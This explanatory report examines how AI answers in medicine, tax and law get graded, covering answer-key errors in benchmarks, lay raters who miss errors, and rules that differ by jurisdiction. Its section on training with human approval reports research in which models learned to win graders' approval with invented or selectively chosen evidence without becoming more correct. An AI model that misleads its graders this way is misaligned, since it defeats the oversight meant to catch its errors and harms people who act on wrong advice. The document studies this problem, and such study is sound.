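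Cecil and Freedman found similar gaps in MedExpert, a benchmark of chatbot answers about pregnancy and young adults' mental health, annotated by people with relevant expertise. They sent medical experts 65 sections that the original annotators had passed and GPT-5 had flagged. The experts found errors in 51. Some errors were outside the benchmark's scope, such as the classification of cheeses to avoid in pregnancy, but others could have caused harm, including a claim about how much bleeding is normal after amniocentesis.

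### Choosing the formula, inputs and units

Anyone with a spreadsheet can recheck the arithmetic in a calculation, but they also need to know whether it used the right formula, inputs and units.

Suppose a drug needs a lower dose when kidney function is below 50 mL/min. The patient is a woman of 80 who weighs 50 kg and has a creatinine level of 1.0 mg/dL. Creatinine is a waste product that the kidneys remove from the blood, so a high level suggests that they are working poorly. For women, the Cockcroft-Gault formula is

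(140 − age) × weight / (72 × creatinine) × 0.85

= (60 × 50) / (72 × 1.0) × 0.85 ≈ 35 mL/min.

A newer formula, the 2021 CKD-EPI equation, doesn't use weight. For a woman whose creatinine is above 0.7 mg/dL, it is

142 × (creatinine / 0.7)^(−1.2) × 0.9938^age × 1.012

= 142 × 0.652 × 0.608 × 1.012 ≈ 57 mL/min per 1.73 m².

The arithmetic is correct in both results, but the first calls for the lower dose and the second for the full dose. The units also differ, because the second result is scaled to a body surface area of 1.73 m². If the woman is 155 cm tall, her surface area is about 1.47 m², and her own kidney function by this equation is about 48 mL/min, just below the threshold.

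A grader who enters the same numbers into an online calculator will confirm whichever formula the answer used. To judge the dose, the grader needs to know which formula the manufacturer used to set the threshold. For many older drugs, it was Cockcroft-Gault. Unit errors are easier to spot. Many countries report creatinine in micromoles per litre, and this patient's level would be 88.4 in those units. Entering that number into the first formula gives 0.4 mL/min, which would mean her kidneys had almost stopped working.

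### How models do on tax and medical calculations

Models make many errors of this kind in tests of tax calculation. *TaxCalcBench* (Bock, Molisee and colleagues, 2025) gave models all the information needed to complete 51 fairly simple US federal tax returns. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model tested, got every checked line right on 32% of returns.

In one return, Claude Opus 4 correctly added 10% of $16,550 and 12% of $9,450 to get a tax of $2,789. But taxpayers with taxable income below $100,000 have to use an official table, which gives $2,792. In another, Gemini 2.5 Flash compared a household's income with the 2024 poverty line of $15,060, but the 2024 form uses the previous year's line of $14,580.

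Newer models still make many mistakes when they fill in a tax return directly. *Law And Order* (Han, Takashima and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-6 got 38% of the benchmark's returns for 2025 entirely right, or 66% with web search. When it instead wrote a program from the official forms and instructions, ran it on a separate set of worked examples and corrected whatever didn't match, the finished program got every return right. A program also applies the same rule every time, and a reviewer can inspect each line. But the test returns used only about 73% of the program's branches, so it could still contain errors that affect less common situations.

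Tax advisers do more than complete returns from a full set of facts. Vals AI's *Tax Agent Bench*, updated in September 2026, consists mainly of research questions about corporate tax, which an AI grades against rubrics written by tax professionals. The best scores were 88% on calculations, 73% on forms and filings, and 71% on questions about disputes and which rules and rulings apply. The top model, Claude Fable 5.1, averaged 78% but met every criterion on only 49% of questions. Vals AI also checks whether each cited source exists and is authoritative, and deducts up to 30% of the score if not. This catches invented rulings, but a real ruling may still not apply to the case.

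Having the right formula can make an AI model's medical calculations much more accurate. In MedCalc-Bench, a model reads a patient's notes and calculates a medical score using one of 55 formulas or scoring systems. In *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, Krohn-Grimberghe (2026) tested GLM-4.6V, a mid-range model, on a corrected version of the benchmark. Its accuracy rose from 52% to 82% when it was given the formula with the question. Doctors look up such formulas too, so Krohn-Grimberghe argues that the original test mostly measures memory and arithmetic. Most of the remaining mistakes involved arithmetic or taking the wrong value from the notes, such as one from an earlier hospital stay.

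### Mistakes in the answer keys

A calculated answer key can be wrong, even though it can look more objective than a specialist's opinion. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) audited the first release of MedCalc-Bench. Its creators had used GPT-4 to extract values from patients' notes, and scripts to calculate the scores from them. In one case GPT-4 seems to have confused haemoglobin with albumin, another blood protein. Another question required a correction meant for patients with high blood sugar, but the patient's blood sugar was low.

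Ye and colleagues ran five copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro on each of the 1,047 test questions, with web search and a tool for running code but without the original answer. The researchers usually accepted a new answer only if at least four copies gave the same one. The new answer differed from the original by more than 5% on 220 questions, and on another 66 the copies agreed that the answer couldn't be calculated from the notes. Together these make up 27% of the test.

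Three physicians then worked out the answers to 50 of the most disputed questions, one physician per question. Their answers matched the original key on 10 questions and Gemini's answers on 37. These were the worst cases, so the original key's overall accuracy is much higher than 10 out of 50. Gemini's answers differed from the physicians' on 13 questions, which is a reason not to replace one AI-written key with another without checking the new one.

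Ye and colleagues estimate that errors in the original key lowered the measured accuracy of leading models by 16 to 23 percentage points. The errors also affected training. The researchers trained one copy of a small model on the original answers and another on the new ones. The copy trained on the new answers averaged 52% on the physicians' 50 questions, compared with 38% for the other.

Krohn-Grimberghe found more than 20 errors in the benchmark's calculators. In one, a misspelling of "liver disease" meant that no patient received points for the condition. The code for the 2021 CKD-EPI equation used the women's value of 0.7 for men, instead of 0.9. For any man with a creatinine above 0.9 mg/dL, this makes kidney function look about 26% lower than it should. A grader could recheck all the arithmetic in such a case without finding the mistake.

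Tax software can contain the same kind of error. Han and colleagues compared 50 calculations written by Claude Opus 5.5 with the reference versions, and seven gave different results for some taxpayers. Claude was wrong in six. In the seventh, the reference version used $400,000 for certain widowed taxpayers, where the official instructions specify $200,000.

DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, combined coded rules with specialist review in a test of 55 tax cases for 2025. An accountant designed ten starting cases, and a language model wrote facts that would trigger a wide range of tax rules. Software applied the coded rules to produce the correct return and a record of every rule used, and an accountant reviewed all 55 cases and their returns.

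## What non-specialists miss, and why they grade with confidence

In Cecil and Freedman's study, even the first-pass annotators with medical training missed most of the errors that later reviewers found. Other researchers have tested people with no training, usually by asking them to judge medical or legal advice without telling them who wrote it.

### Medical answers judged by the public

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, had GPT-3 answer 150 questions that users had asked doctors on HealthTap, a telemedicine site. Four physicians judged whether each GPT-3 answer was accurate, choosing yes, maybe or no. The study classed answers rated mostly "maybe" or worse as low accuracy, and 44% fell into that group. Some of these answers were therefore doubtful rather than plainly wrong.

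In the main experiment, 96 members of the public each judged ten answers without knowing their source. The answers were drawn at random from 30 by doctors and 60 by GPT-3, of which half were high-accuracy and half low-accuracy.

| | Doctors | GPT-3, high accuracy | GPT-3, low accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers who called the answer valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthiness (1 to 5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
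| Completeness (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow the advice (1 to 5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

The low-accuracy GPT-3 answers did slightly better than the doctors' on every measure, but none of the differences was statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't show that people prefer bad AI advice to a doctor's. Shekar and colleagues also didn't sort the doctors' answers by accuracy, so readers may have been right to reject some of them. Comparing the two sets of GPT-3 answers is more informative. Readers accepted 87% of the answers that physicians had doubted, not much less than the 95% they accepted of the good ones.

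GPT-3 dates from 2020, and newer evidence is more mixed. *But it sounded confident* (Denecke and Gabarron, 2026) surveyed 115 people in August 2025 about 15 short chatbot exchanges on chest pain, rashes, headaches with disturbed vision, heartburn and a child's fever. Five of the exchanges contained inaccurate advice. On average across those five, 58% of people disagreed that the advice was accurate, 19% were neutral and 23% accepted it. They also rejected 14% of the accurate advice.

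These people caught far more than the readers of GPT-3's answers did. They were judging familiar complaints, and the survey asked them directly about accuracy. Detection still varied widely by error. About 77% rejected the bad advice on heartburn, but only 42% did so for chest pain, and the same share for headaches. Denecke and Gabarron judged the accuracy of the advice without a clinician's review, so these figures are rough.

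*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested three stronger models, ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5, on 30 questions from a public medical forum. Five physicians and ten lay people rated the answers without knowing which model had written them. The physicians saw clear differences and gave ChatGPT the best scores for accuracy, completeness and low potential for harm. The lay people rated all three models favourably and about equally, but they were asked about trustworthiness, clarity and usability, not accuracy. Equally clear answers can differ in accuracy, so part of the contrast arises because the two groups rated different qualities. Still, a developer who asked lay raters only about trust and clarity would have had little reason to choose the model that the physicians considered safest.

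### Legal advice from an unnamed source

In *Objection Overruled!* (2024), Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues ran a similar comparison on 18 short problems in British traffic, planning and property law. Three lawyers, one for each field, and GPT-4o wrote advice on them. Each participant read nine answers from each source and rated from 1 to 9 how confident they would feel acting on the advice.

Among the 50 people who didn't know the source, GPT-4o's advice received an average rating of 7.23 and the lawyers' 6.74. GPT-4o's advice was again rated higher in a second experiment with 78 new people, at 7.08 to 6.82. Another 50 people saw the source of each answer, and their ratings of 7.42 for GPT-4o and 7.30 for the lawyers did not differ significantly.

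These ratings measure how willing participants were to act on the advice. Schneiders and colleagues did not have anyone check whether the advice was correct, so participants who preferred GPT-4o may have been right to prefer it. The gap is also only a quarter to half a point on a nine-point scale. But a developer who trained a model on preferences like these would reward GPT-4o's way of answering over the lawyers' without knowing whose advice was better.

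In one published example, a user wants to build a metal fence, but the council has insisted on plain timber. GPT-4o advised the user to comply and cited section 106 of the main planning act, which is about obligations that developers take on. The lawyer replied that a fence within the height limits normally needs no planning permission, and that the rules don't restrict its material or colour unless the building is listed or in a protected area. Both answers cite legislation and sound reasonable. A reader who doesn't know planning law can't tell from the text that GPT-4o's advice may lead the user to give up a fence they were entitled to build.

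### Three doctors at different stages of training

Reviewers with more training do not always find more errors. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues (2025) took 70 questions that hospital staff had sent in 2023 to the drug information centre at Hannover Medical School, where doctors and pharmacists advise colleagues on medicines. They put the same questions to ChatGPT 3.5. Three doctors then read the centre's and ChatGPT's answers to each question and said whether they had found any factual errors.

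| Evaluator | ChatGPT answers flagged | Drug centre answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| "Beginner" (resident, 1 year of experience) | 32 (45.7%) | 4 (5.7%) |
| "Advanced" (resident, 4 years) | 23 (32.9%) | 5 (7.1%) |
| "Expert" (clinical pharmacologist, 23 years) | 39 (55.7%) | 12 (17.1%) |

The doctor with four years of experience flagged fewer of ChatGPT's answers than the doctor with one year. The study had only one person at each level, so the difference could easily reflect individual habits rather than training. The study also included no generalists, since all three evaluators were doctors and the two residents were near-specialists.

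Krichevsky and colleagues also had no list of the actual errors, so they couldn't tell whether an evaluator who flagged more was more perceptive or merely stricter. Agreement among the three evaluators, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.486, far below the 0.80 that researchers usually want. Nobody told the evaluators which answers came from ChatGPT, but they identified nearly all of them, which may have made them more suspicious.

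ChatGPT described Actrapid, a brand of insulin, as a painkiller, a mistake that anyone who looked up the name would catch. The most serious lapses that another doctor found in the drug centre's answers were omissions, such as failing to mention that aspirin raises the risk of bleeding in a patient on tinzaparin, a blood thinner. The expert flagged about three times as many of the drug centre's answers as the beginner did, and the evaluators' comments show that they counted some omissions as errors. The numbers are small, but they fit the idea that experience helps most with spotting omissions.

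### What makes a wrong answer look right

Fluent writing is one likely reason. Participants in Shekar and colleagues' experiment found GPT-3's answers significantly easier to understand than the doctors', whether or not the answers were accurate. Length can't explain the difference, because both sets of answers averaged between 40 and 47 words. One user asked how to tape their fingers for American football. The doctor's reply was full of typing errors, but it warned that rolled-up tape can tighten and cut off circulation. GPT-3 gave tidy instructions for taping the fingers together and left the warning out. A reader who takes careful writing as a sign of careful thinking will prefer GPT-3's answer.

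Length can make an answer seem complete. Richter, Buszello and colleagues reviewed ten studies in *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* (2026) and found that AI replies tended to be longer and to contain more information, which made them seem clearer to patients, though some were inaccurate. Specialists may respond to length too. In a 2026 survey, *User evaluation of AI- and human-generated responses in digital health communication*, three physiotherapists rated an AI reply of about 290 words above a human reply of 55 words for both accuracy and comprehensiveness. Because they compared only one pair of replies, the effect of length can't be separated from that of quality.

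People don't always prefer the longer answer, though. In the Hannover study, ChatGPT's answers had a median of 186 words and the drug centre's had 77, yet each of the three doctors preferred the drug centre's answer at least 97% of the time. GPT-4o's legal advice averaged 124 words and the lawyers' averaged 170, but lay people still preferred GPT-4o's. Its advice was also harder to read by a standard formula, and Schneiders and colleagues suggest that people may have mistaken complexity for quality, which a simple correction for length would not have caught.

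The evidence that a confident tone sways people is weaker than one might expect. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) cites earlier research in which people approved flawed answers that sounded assertive. But Denecke and Gabarron varied the tone of their chatbot's advice and found that it made little difference to people's trust, while accuracy mattered much more. People tended to hear the chatbot as confident even when its wording was tentative. The survey's 15 exchanges did not cover every combination of tone and accuracy, so it can't rule out an effect, but it gives developers little reason to hope that a few cautious phrases will make raters more careful.

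Citations can mislead even specialists. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians answered 16 questions each. They then saw an AI model's answer with its sources, judged whether each source supported it, and could change their own answer. Overall, this raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%.

The exceptions are the cases in which the physician had been right and the model was wrong. Physicians kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 such cases when they thought none of the sources supported the model's answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. The researchers didn't assign supportive citations at random, and a physician who already found the answer persuasive may have read its sources more generously. Still, these physicians could assess a dermatology paper. A lay rater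 who follows the link and finds the right disease in the title has even less basis for judging whether the paper supports the answer.

Citations are hard to ignore because they are usually a good sign. On questions that three physicians rated, the model was right 92.9% of the time when a majority found a supporting source and 65.8% of the time when a majority did not. A grader who trusts well-supported answers will judge most of them correctly, but is most likely to be misled when a real source seems to support a wrong answer.

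Some graders check only what they know how to check, as Google told its contractors to do in 2024. Unless they say so, a developer may mistake their verdict on part of an answer for a verdict on the whole. The four-year resident in Hannover gave ChatGPT and the drug centre the same median score for language, 5 out of 5, but for quality of information gave ChatGPT a 2 and the drug centre a 5. Someone able to judge only the writing would have rated the two equally.

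Wen and colleagues saw the same habit in computer science students grading programs. The students could run any tests they liked, but in a pilot they wrote only 2.4 tests per program on average, with simple inputs. A program that failed on large or unusual inputs could pass all of these tests.

An AI assistant may not make up for what a person doesn't know to ask. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a 2026 randomised study of 1,298 people, models alone identified the relevant medical condition in 94.9% of cases. People who consulted those models identified it in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than people using another source of their choice. The researchers attribute the failure to how people and models interacted. The participants were seeking advice, not grading it, but a lay rater who questions a chatbot about a doubtful answer could have the same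 trouble.

Lay raters may also mark an answer down for professional caution. Schneiders and colleagues note that lawyers tend to give both sides and avoid promising an outcome, while language models often sound surer than they should. When asked whether a landlord could enforce a "no pets" clause after agreeing to a dog, the lawyer called the tenant's main argument "a hard argument to make" and explained what it would depend on. A client needs that caveat, but a lay rater could mistake it for a lack of knowledge.

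No experiment here tested that explanation directly. The lawyer was the more definite of the two about the fence, and in Shekar and colleagues' examples, a doctor said that lung reduction surgery would not fix air trapped under a patient's skin, while GPT-3 said it might. Knowing the source may matter more. People who knew a lawyer had written the advice rated it 7.30, while those who didn't know rated it 6.74. Hiding the source from raters removes a bias but also a reason to take a cautious answer seriously.

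### Why graders stay confident

People who are often wrong can still be sure of themselves. In another of Shekar and colleagues' experiments, 98 people guessed whether a doctor or an AI model had written each answer. They were right about half the time, but rated their confidence at nearly 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong. They were judging authorship, not accuracy, so this is only indirect evidence about grading. But Recchia and colleagues' freelancers also became more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers after researching them.

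Lack of feedback probably explains much of this. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discuss five of them with an AI assistant and answer again. The researchers told some assistants to argue for the right answer in each of the first four conversations and others to argue for the wrong one. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation and others never did.

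| | Persuaded by an assistant with a record of being right | Persuaded by an assistant with a record of being wrong |
|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Without feedback | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, people did not learn to distrust an assistant that had misled them in every conversation. Jones and colleagues treat the two figures in the bottom row as effectively the same. They also found little sign that true claims are easier to argue for. True claims had an advantage only when people were already very confident in their own answer, and a lay rater has little reason to be that confident about a cardiology question.

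Most graders get no feedback, but a developer could provide it by showing them how they did on answers with known errors. The benefit might be smaller than in the experiment, because the assistants there were always right or always wrong at first, while a real model is usually right and occasionally badly wrong. In the first of the four experiments, even people who received feedback did not trust an assistant that had been right half the time significantly more than one that had always been wrong. Learning that a model is sometimes wrong also doesn't teach a grader which answers to doubt.

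### Training a model on the approval of people who can't check it

Wen and colleagues tested whether training on people's approval makes answers more convincing without making them more correct. They used two small models. One answered questions about long stories by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice, and the other wrote short programs. For the story questions, the researchers used the usual method: they collected human ratings, trained a separate model to predict them, and adjusted the answering model to get high predicted ratings. They had too few ratings to do this for the programs, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests, which resembled how the students had graded.

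People then graded answers from before and after training. Thirty-five freelancers, many of them teachers, writers or students, had three minutes per story question, and ten students of computing or electronics had ten minutes per program. Training raised the share of answers the graders approved by 6 to 14 percentage points, depending on the set-up, but hardly changed the share that were correct.

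The graders also became worse at spotting mistakes. In one version of the story task, they approved 41.0% of wrong answers before the model's training and 65.1% afterwards. In another, the figure rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. They were often confident in these verdicts. The model had learned to support wrong choices with invented or selectively chosen evidence, and with arguments that were consistent but untrue. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes people usually look for.

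The experiment behind these numbers had serious flaws, so they are weaker evidence against lay grading than they seem. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that it cut the stories so short that about 86% to 88% of the questions could no longer be answered. The model that predicted human ratings, and so graded answers during training, didn't see the story at all. When the model being trained couldn't find the right answer and the grader couldn't recognise it, training could only improve the model's arguments. The code also cut off roughly a third of the programming problems.

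When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They corrected only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human grading. They still accept that training on human feedback can reward a model for misleading people, and say this has happened in commercial systems trained on user feedback.

The correction weakens the claim that ordinary training teaches models to mislead. It is less reassuring about lay grading, because a grader that can't see the story is much like a lay rater who doesn't know the medicine. Neither team tried giving the full story to the model being trained but not to its grader, which would most closely match a lay person grading a model that knows more than they do. In that setup, the model might learn to give correct answers because they are easier to argue for, or it might learn to say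 whatever sounds best.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that changes that made models more persuasive on political topics also tended to make them less accurate. The most persuasive instruction was to use plenty of information, which significantly lowered the share of accurate claims among the most persuasive models. More than 30% of GPT-4.5's claims were inaccurate, about 13 percentage points more than for the much older GPT-3.5. A dense set of facts could impress a lay rater who is grading a tax answer and can't check them in the same way, although the rater isn't being asked to change their politics.

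### What missed errors do to a score

Missed errors make every model look better than it is, and they can also make the worse of two models look like the better one. The share of answers that graders report as wrong is

measured error rate = sensitivity × true error rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true error rate).

The first part is the errors they catch, and the second is the sound answers they flag by mistake. Suppose graders catch 30% of errors and pass 95% of sound answers. For a model that is wrong 20% of the time, they report

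0.3 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.06 + 0.04 = 10%.

For a model that is wrong 10% of the time, they report

0.3 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.03 + 0.045 = 7.5%.

The second model makes half as many errors, but it is scored as making only a quarter fewer. Most of its flagged answers are sound, so a developer who studied them to learn what to fix would mostly find false alarms.

The readers of GPT-3's medical answers were worse at catching errors than these imaginary graders. If a low-accuracy answer counts as an error, they caught 13% of the errors and passed 95% of the good answers. If they had graded a set with 44% low-accuracy answers, the share in Shekar and colleagues' full collection, they would have reported an error rate of about 8.5%.

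Graders catch some kinds of error more reliably than others, as the heartburn and chest pain examples showed, so their scores can put models in the wrong order. Suppose model A makes subtle errors, such as missing a drug interaction, in 15% of its answers, and model B makes obvious ones, such as answering the wrong question, in 8%. Assume for simplicity that the graders never flag a sound answer.

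| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True error rate | 15% | 8% |
| Share of errors caught | 1 in 5 | 4 in 5 |
| Measured error rate | 3% | 6.4% |

Model A is wrong nearly twice as often as model B but appears to be wrong less than half as often. A developer who relied on these scores would release the worse model. Training on the grades would also penalize model B's obvious errors far more than model A's subtle ones, so it would do more to remove the errors that users could have noticed themselves.

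Grading more answers would only make the developer more certain of the wrong ranking, and adding more raters of the same kind can make the ranking worse. If five raters vote on each answer and their mistakes are unrelated, model A's measured error rate falls to 0.9% and model B's rises to 7.5%. If the developer instead flags every answer that at least one rater objects to, the rates are about 10% for A and 8% for B, which puts the models in the right order. This would not work if the raters all lack the same knowledge.

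A developer who knows how good the graders are can work backwards from the score:

true error rate = (measured error rate − (1 − specificity)) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

For the first example, this gives (0.10 − 0.05) / (0.3 + 0.95 − 1) = 20%. But the developer needs the right sensitivity for each model. Using an average of one in two for both models A and B would give 6% and 12.8%, which still ranks them in the wrong order. To measure sensitivity for each model, someone has to find the errors in a sample of its answers, including the subtle ones that the graders missed.

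## Rules that differ by country, state or court

Graders easily miss that an answer follows another place's rules. The rule is correct somewhere, so a grader who looks up the cited statute or guideline will find it and may then trust the answer more. The question may not show which place's rules apply, because someone asking about a landlord or a cough medicine may not think to say where they live.

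Much of the law people ask about is local. *Place Matters* (2025), which compares how well models know the law of different places, points out that very little law is truly international. The few international subjects seldom matter to people handling their own family, employment or tenancy disputes.

### One deadline in two states

Suppose a tenant moves out on June 1, and on June 19 the landlord returns the deposit minus an itemized list of deductions. The tenant asks an AI model whether the landlord can still keep part of the money. The model replies that landlords have 21 days, so reasonable deductions are allowed.

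That is right in California, where section 1950.5 of the Civil Code gives landlords 21 calendar days to send an itemised statement and any remaining deposit. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 414* (2025), an analysis of a bill about deposits, and California Courts' *Guide to security deposits in California* both give this deadline.

In New York, section 7-108 of the General Obligations Law (New York State Senate, *Deposits made by tenants of non-rent stabilized dwelling units*) gives a landlord 14 days after a tenant moves out to itemize any deductions and return the rest of the deposit. A landlord who misses the deadline forfeits "any right to retain any portion of the deposit."

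| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Time allowed | 21 days | 14 days |
| Last day if the tenant leaves on June 1 | June 22 | June 15 |
| Statement provided on June 19 | In time | Four days late |
| Can the landlord keep part of the deposit? | Yes, for permitted costs | No |
| Grade for the model's answer | Correct | Wrong |

If the landlord deducted $600, a New York tenant who believed the model would give up money that the landlord had no right to keep. An answer based on the 14-day rule would be just as wrong in California, where a tenant who relied on it could sue on a bad claim.

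The two laws are otherwise similar, which makes the mistake harder to catch. Both states let the tenant ask for an inspection before moving out, forbid deductions for ordinary wear and tear, make the landlord prove that the amount kept was reasonable, and generally limit the deposit to one month's rent. A grader could check a California answer against New York law on these four points, find them all correct and stop before checking the deadline.

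The New York Appellate Digest (2024) describes a landlord who submitted the statement six days after New York's deadline. That was about 20 days after the tenant left, which would have been in time in California.

### Questions that name no place

Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, tested which country's rules models apply when nobody tells them the country. They wrote 60 short prompts, such as "unemployment insurance and its coverage", in English and Chinese. Seven American and Chinese models answered both versions of each prompt under three sets of instructions. A bilingual annotator recorded which country's rules each of the 2,520 responses was based on.

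When Wang and Suresh told seven models to give a single answer, the models assumed American rules in 74.5% of their responses to English prompts and Chinese rules in 53.3% of their responses to Chinese ones. Without that instruction, responses to English prompts often compared several countries or stayed general. The prompts were bare phrases, and a real question might contain clues to the country, such as a currency or the name of an agency. Still, all seven models showed the same pattern, so a Chinese speaker in Los Angeles or an English speaker in Berlin could easily get the wrong country's rules. Wang and Suresh also cite a report of Canadian accountants correcting AI tax guidance that applied American rules to their clients.

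Graders may make the same assumption as the model about which country's law applies. An American rater reading an answer based on American law may not notice that the user never mentioned a country. Wang and Suresh used human annotators partly because an AI grader could have the same default as the models it was grading.

If a tenant asks about a deadline without naming a state, nobody can say whether "21 days" is correct. A grader can still check whether the answer says which state it applies to or asks where the home is. A generalist could mark that criterion, but someone who knows that the deadline varies by state has to write the criterion first.

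A developer could avoid the problem by adding a state to every test question. That would make grading easier, but it would no longer test whether the model asks which state applies, which is part of the professional standard. Models still have trouble asking for missing facts. In *DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), 26 models interviewed simulated clients in cases based on Chinese and American court decisions. GPT-5.5, the best overall, scored only 0.576 out of 1 on asking the questions that legal experts considered necessary. Those questions covered all kinds of missing facts, not just location.

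### A medical benchmark adapted to Japan

Rubrics can also carry one country's rules into another, even when physicians wrote the criteria, as they did for HealthBench.

In an early study, *Filling the clinical gaps in the benchmark*, Hisada, Endo and colleagues (2025) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to assess how well HealthBench's 5,000 conversations and their criteria suited Japan. The model rated 82% of the conversations as usable there unchanged, but only 39% of the criteria. The criteria counts also add up to 5,000, so each rating seems to cover all the criteria for one conversation rather than a single criterion.

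Under one criterion, advice for a person with diabetes had to recommend more protein from foods such as tempeh, cottage cheese and Greek yogurt. An answer that suggested tofu and natto did not meet it. Another criterion allowed short-term use of clobetasol, a very strong steroid, without a doctor's supervision, although the drug needs a prescription in Japan. No Japanese doctor checked the AI model's classifications, so the percentages are rough.

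In *JHealthBench-L*, Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) then had physicians adapt 79 of the consultations. GPT-5.5 translated each one into Japanese, searched Japanese sources and drafted changes to the criteria. For example, it could replace American blood pressure categories with those of the Japanese hypertension society. For every criterion in a case, a specialist chose the plain translation, the AI draft or their own wording. Two other physicians reviewed the result, and a group that included physicians settled any objections. The adapted version has 1,022 criteria, compared with 1,030 in the plain translation.

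The researchers briefed the physicians with an example about cough syrup that shows why changing names isn't enough. The original conversation was in Italian, and its rubric penalised a false statement about a product's ingredients. Suppose the criterion deducted points for saying that the Italian syrup contained a certain drug when it didn't. If a comparable Japanese syrup does contain that drug, a criterion with only the name changed would penalise a true statement. For the criterion to keep penalising misinformation, someone has to find out what is in the Japanese product and rewrite the claim.

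The researchers tested 18 models on both versions and used an AI grader, Qwen3.8-27B, to mark the criteria. The average score rose from 0.424 on the translated version to 0.451 on the adapted one. The models ranked similarly on both, with only 14 of the 153 pairs of models changing order (Kendall's tau = 0.817).

The verdicts on individual criteria changed much more. In 44 cases the patient's conversation was the same in both versions, so the researchers could grade the same answers with each rubric.

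| Change to the criterion | Verdicts that differed |
|---|---|
| None (graded a second time) | 7.3% |
| AI reworded the translation | 10.7% |
| Content adapted to Japan | 25.5% |
| Changed during the final reviews | 28.3% |
| All criteria with changed text | 17.7% |

The first row shows how often the AI grader contradicted itself. The other rates include some of that inconsistency, so the changes in the text probably account for about 10 of the 17.7 percentage points.

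One case, about severe chest pain, came from a conversation in Brazilian Portuguese. Claude Opus 5.5 told the Japanese user to call 119, Japan's ambulance number, and not to drive. The answer scored 0.51 under the translated rubric, which required Brazil's emergency numbers, and 0.84 under the adapted rubric.

Across all models, none of the 54 answers to this question met the translated criterion about calling an ambulance, which was worth nine points and gave a Brazilian phone number. When the criterion gave the Japanese number instead, 48 answers met it. The mistake did not affect the ranking because every model lost the same nine points, so a developer choosing between models might never notice it. However, training a model on the translated rubric would reward it for giving Japanese patients the Brazilian number.

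Only some of the changed verdicts are about Japan, because the physicians also repaired faults in the original rubrics. One rubric deducted eight points for useful first-aid instructions, and another both rewarded and penalised the same advice about skipping doses of an antidepressant. The researchers checked the AI grader against physicians only on the adapted criteria and assumed it worked equally well on the translated ones.

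### What the AI drafts got right

Specialists rewrote only 45 of the 1,030 criteria (4.4%) completely. They accepted the AI's version of 831 and the plain translation of 149, and deleted five. This suggests that a specialist can adapt a rubric much faster with a good AI draft than from scratch. The researchers budgeted an hour of physicians' time per case, or about 80 hours in total.

The 4.4% makes the job look easier than it was, because the AI proposed only a translation for about half the criteria. The 179 criteria it classified as needing real reworking are a better test. Specialists accepted 157 of those drafts and rewrote just 14 (8%). However, only one specialist compared each draft with the original, and a person editing a plausible draft may accept wording they would not have written themselves.

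The later reviewers, who did not know which wording came from the AI, asked for changes to 5.0% of the AI drafts that specialists had accepted and 14.1% of the plain translations. Specialists may have been wrong to reject some of the AI's drafts, or those criteria may have been harder to adapt.

Hisada and colleagues also report that physicians did most of the changing of point values and most of the splitting or removing of criteria. The researchers take this as a sign of what AI can't yet do, but their prompt had forbidden the AI to make those changes, so the study doesn't show how well it would have made them.

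The AI's remaining mistakes are better evidence for specialist review. The reviewers found five criteria that looked Japanese at first glance but still relied on foreign assumptions. In one kind of mistake, the draft replaced a foreign institution with a Japanese one, but the foreign institution's service doesn't exist in Japan. A generalist who looked up the Japanese institution would have confirmed that it was real and might have missed the mistake.

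Local physicians can instead write the criteria from the start. For *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), 141 physicians in China built 2,500 cases with 30 criteria each, based partly on local practice. This avoids assumptions carried over from existing criteria but takes many more specialists.

### Real authority from the wrong place

Lawyers must also consider the rank of a court or legislature, as well as its territory. A California appeal court's decision may persuade a New York judge but doesn't bind them. *LexAgentHallu* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that do legal work, counts several kinds of citation error separately. A model may invent a source, cite a real one that doesn't apply to the case, or get a source's rank or territory wrong, for instance by using a local regulation to override a higher-ranking statute.

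*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that graders should check whether a source supports the particular claim, not just whether it exists. In its sample, every source named was real and on topic, so a grader who checked only those two things would have found nothing wrong. Its proposed tests include rules that are true in one legal system and false in another. A good answer would rely on legal authority from the relevant jurisdiction or state where its claim applies.

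*CanLegalRAGBench* (2026) gives some idea of how common the problem is when models answer from Canadian legal documents supplied to them. Only 4% of the errors that an AI grader flagged involved a mistake about a document's jurisdiction. But the grader was wrong in about 60% of cases, so jurisdiction accounts for roughly a tenth of the real errors, not a tenth of all answers. Models that answer from memory may do worse, because they aren't limited to one country's documents.

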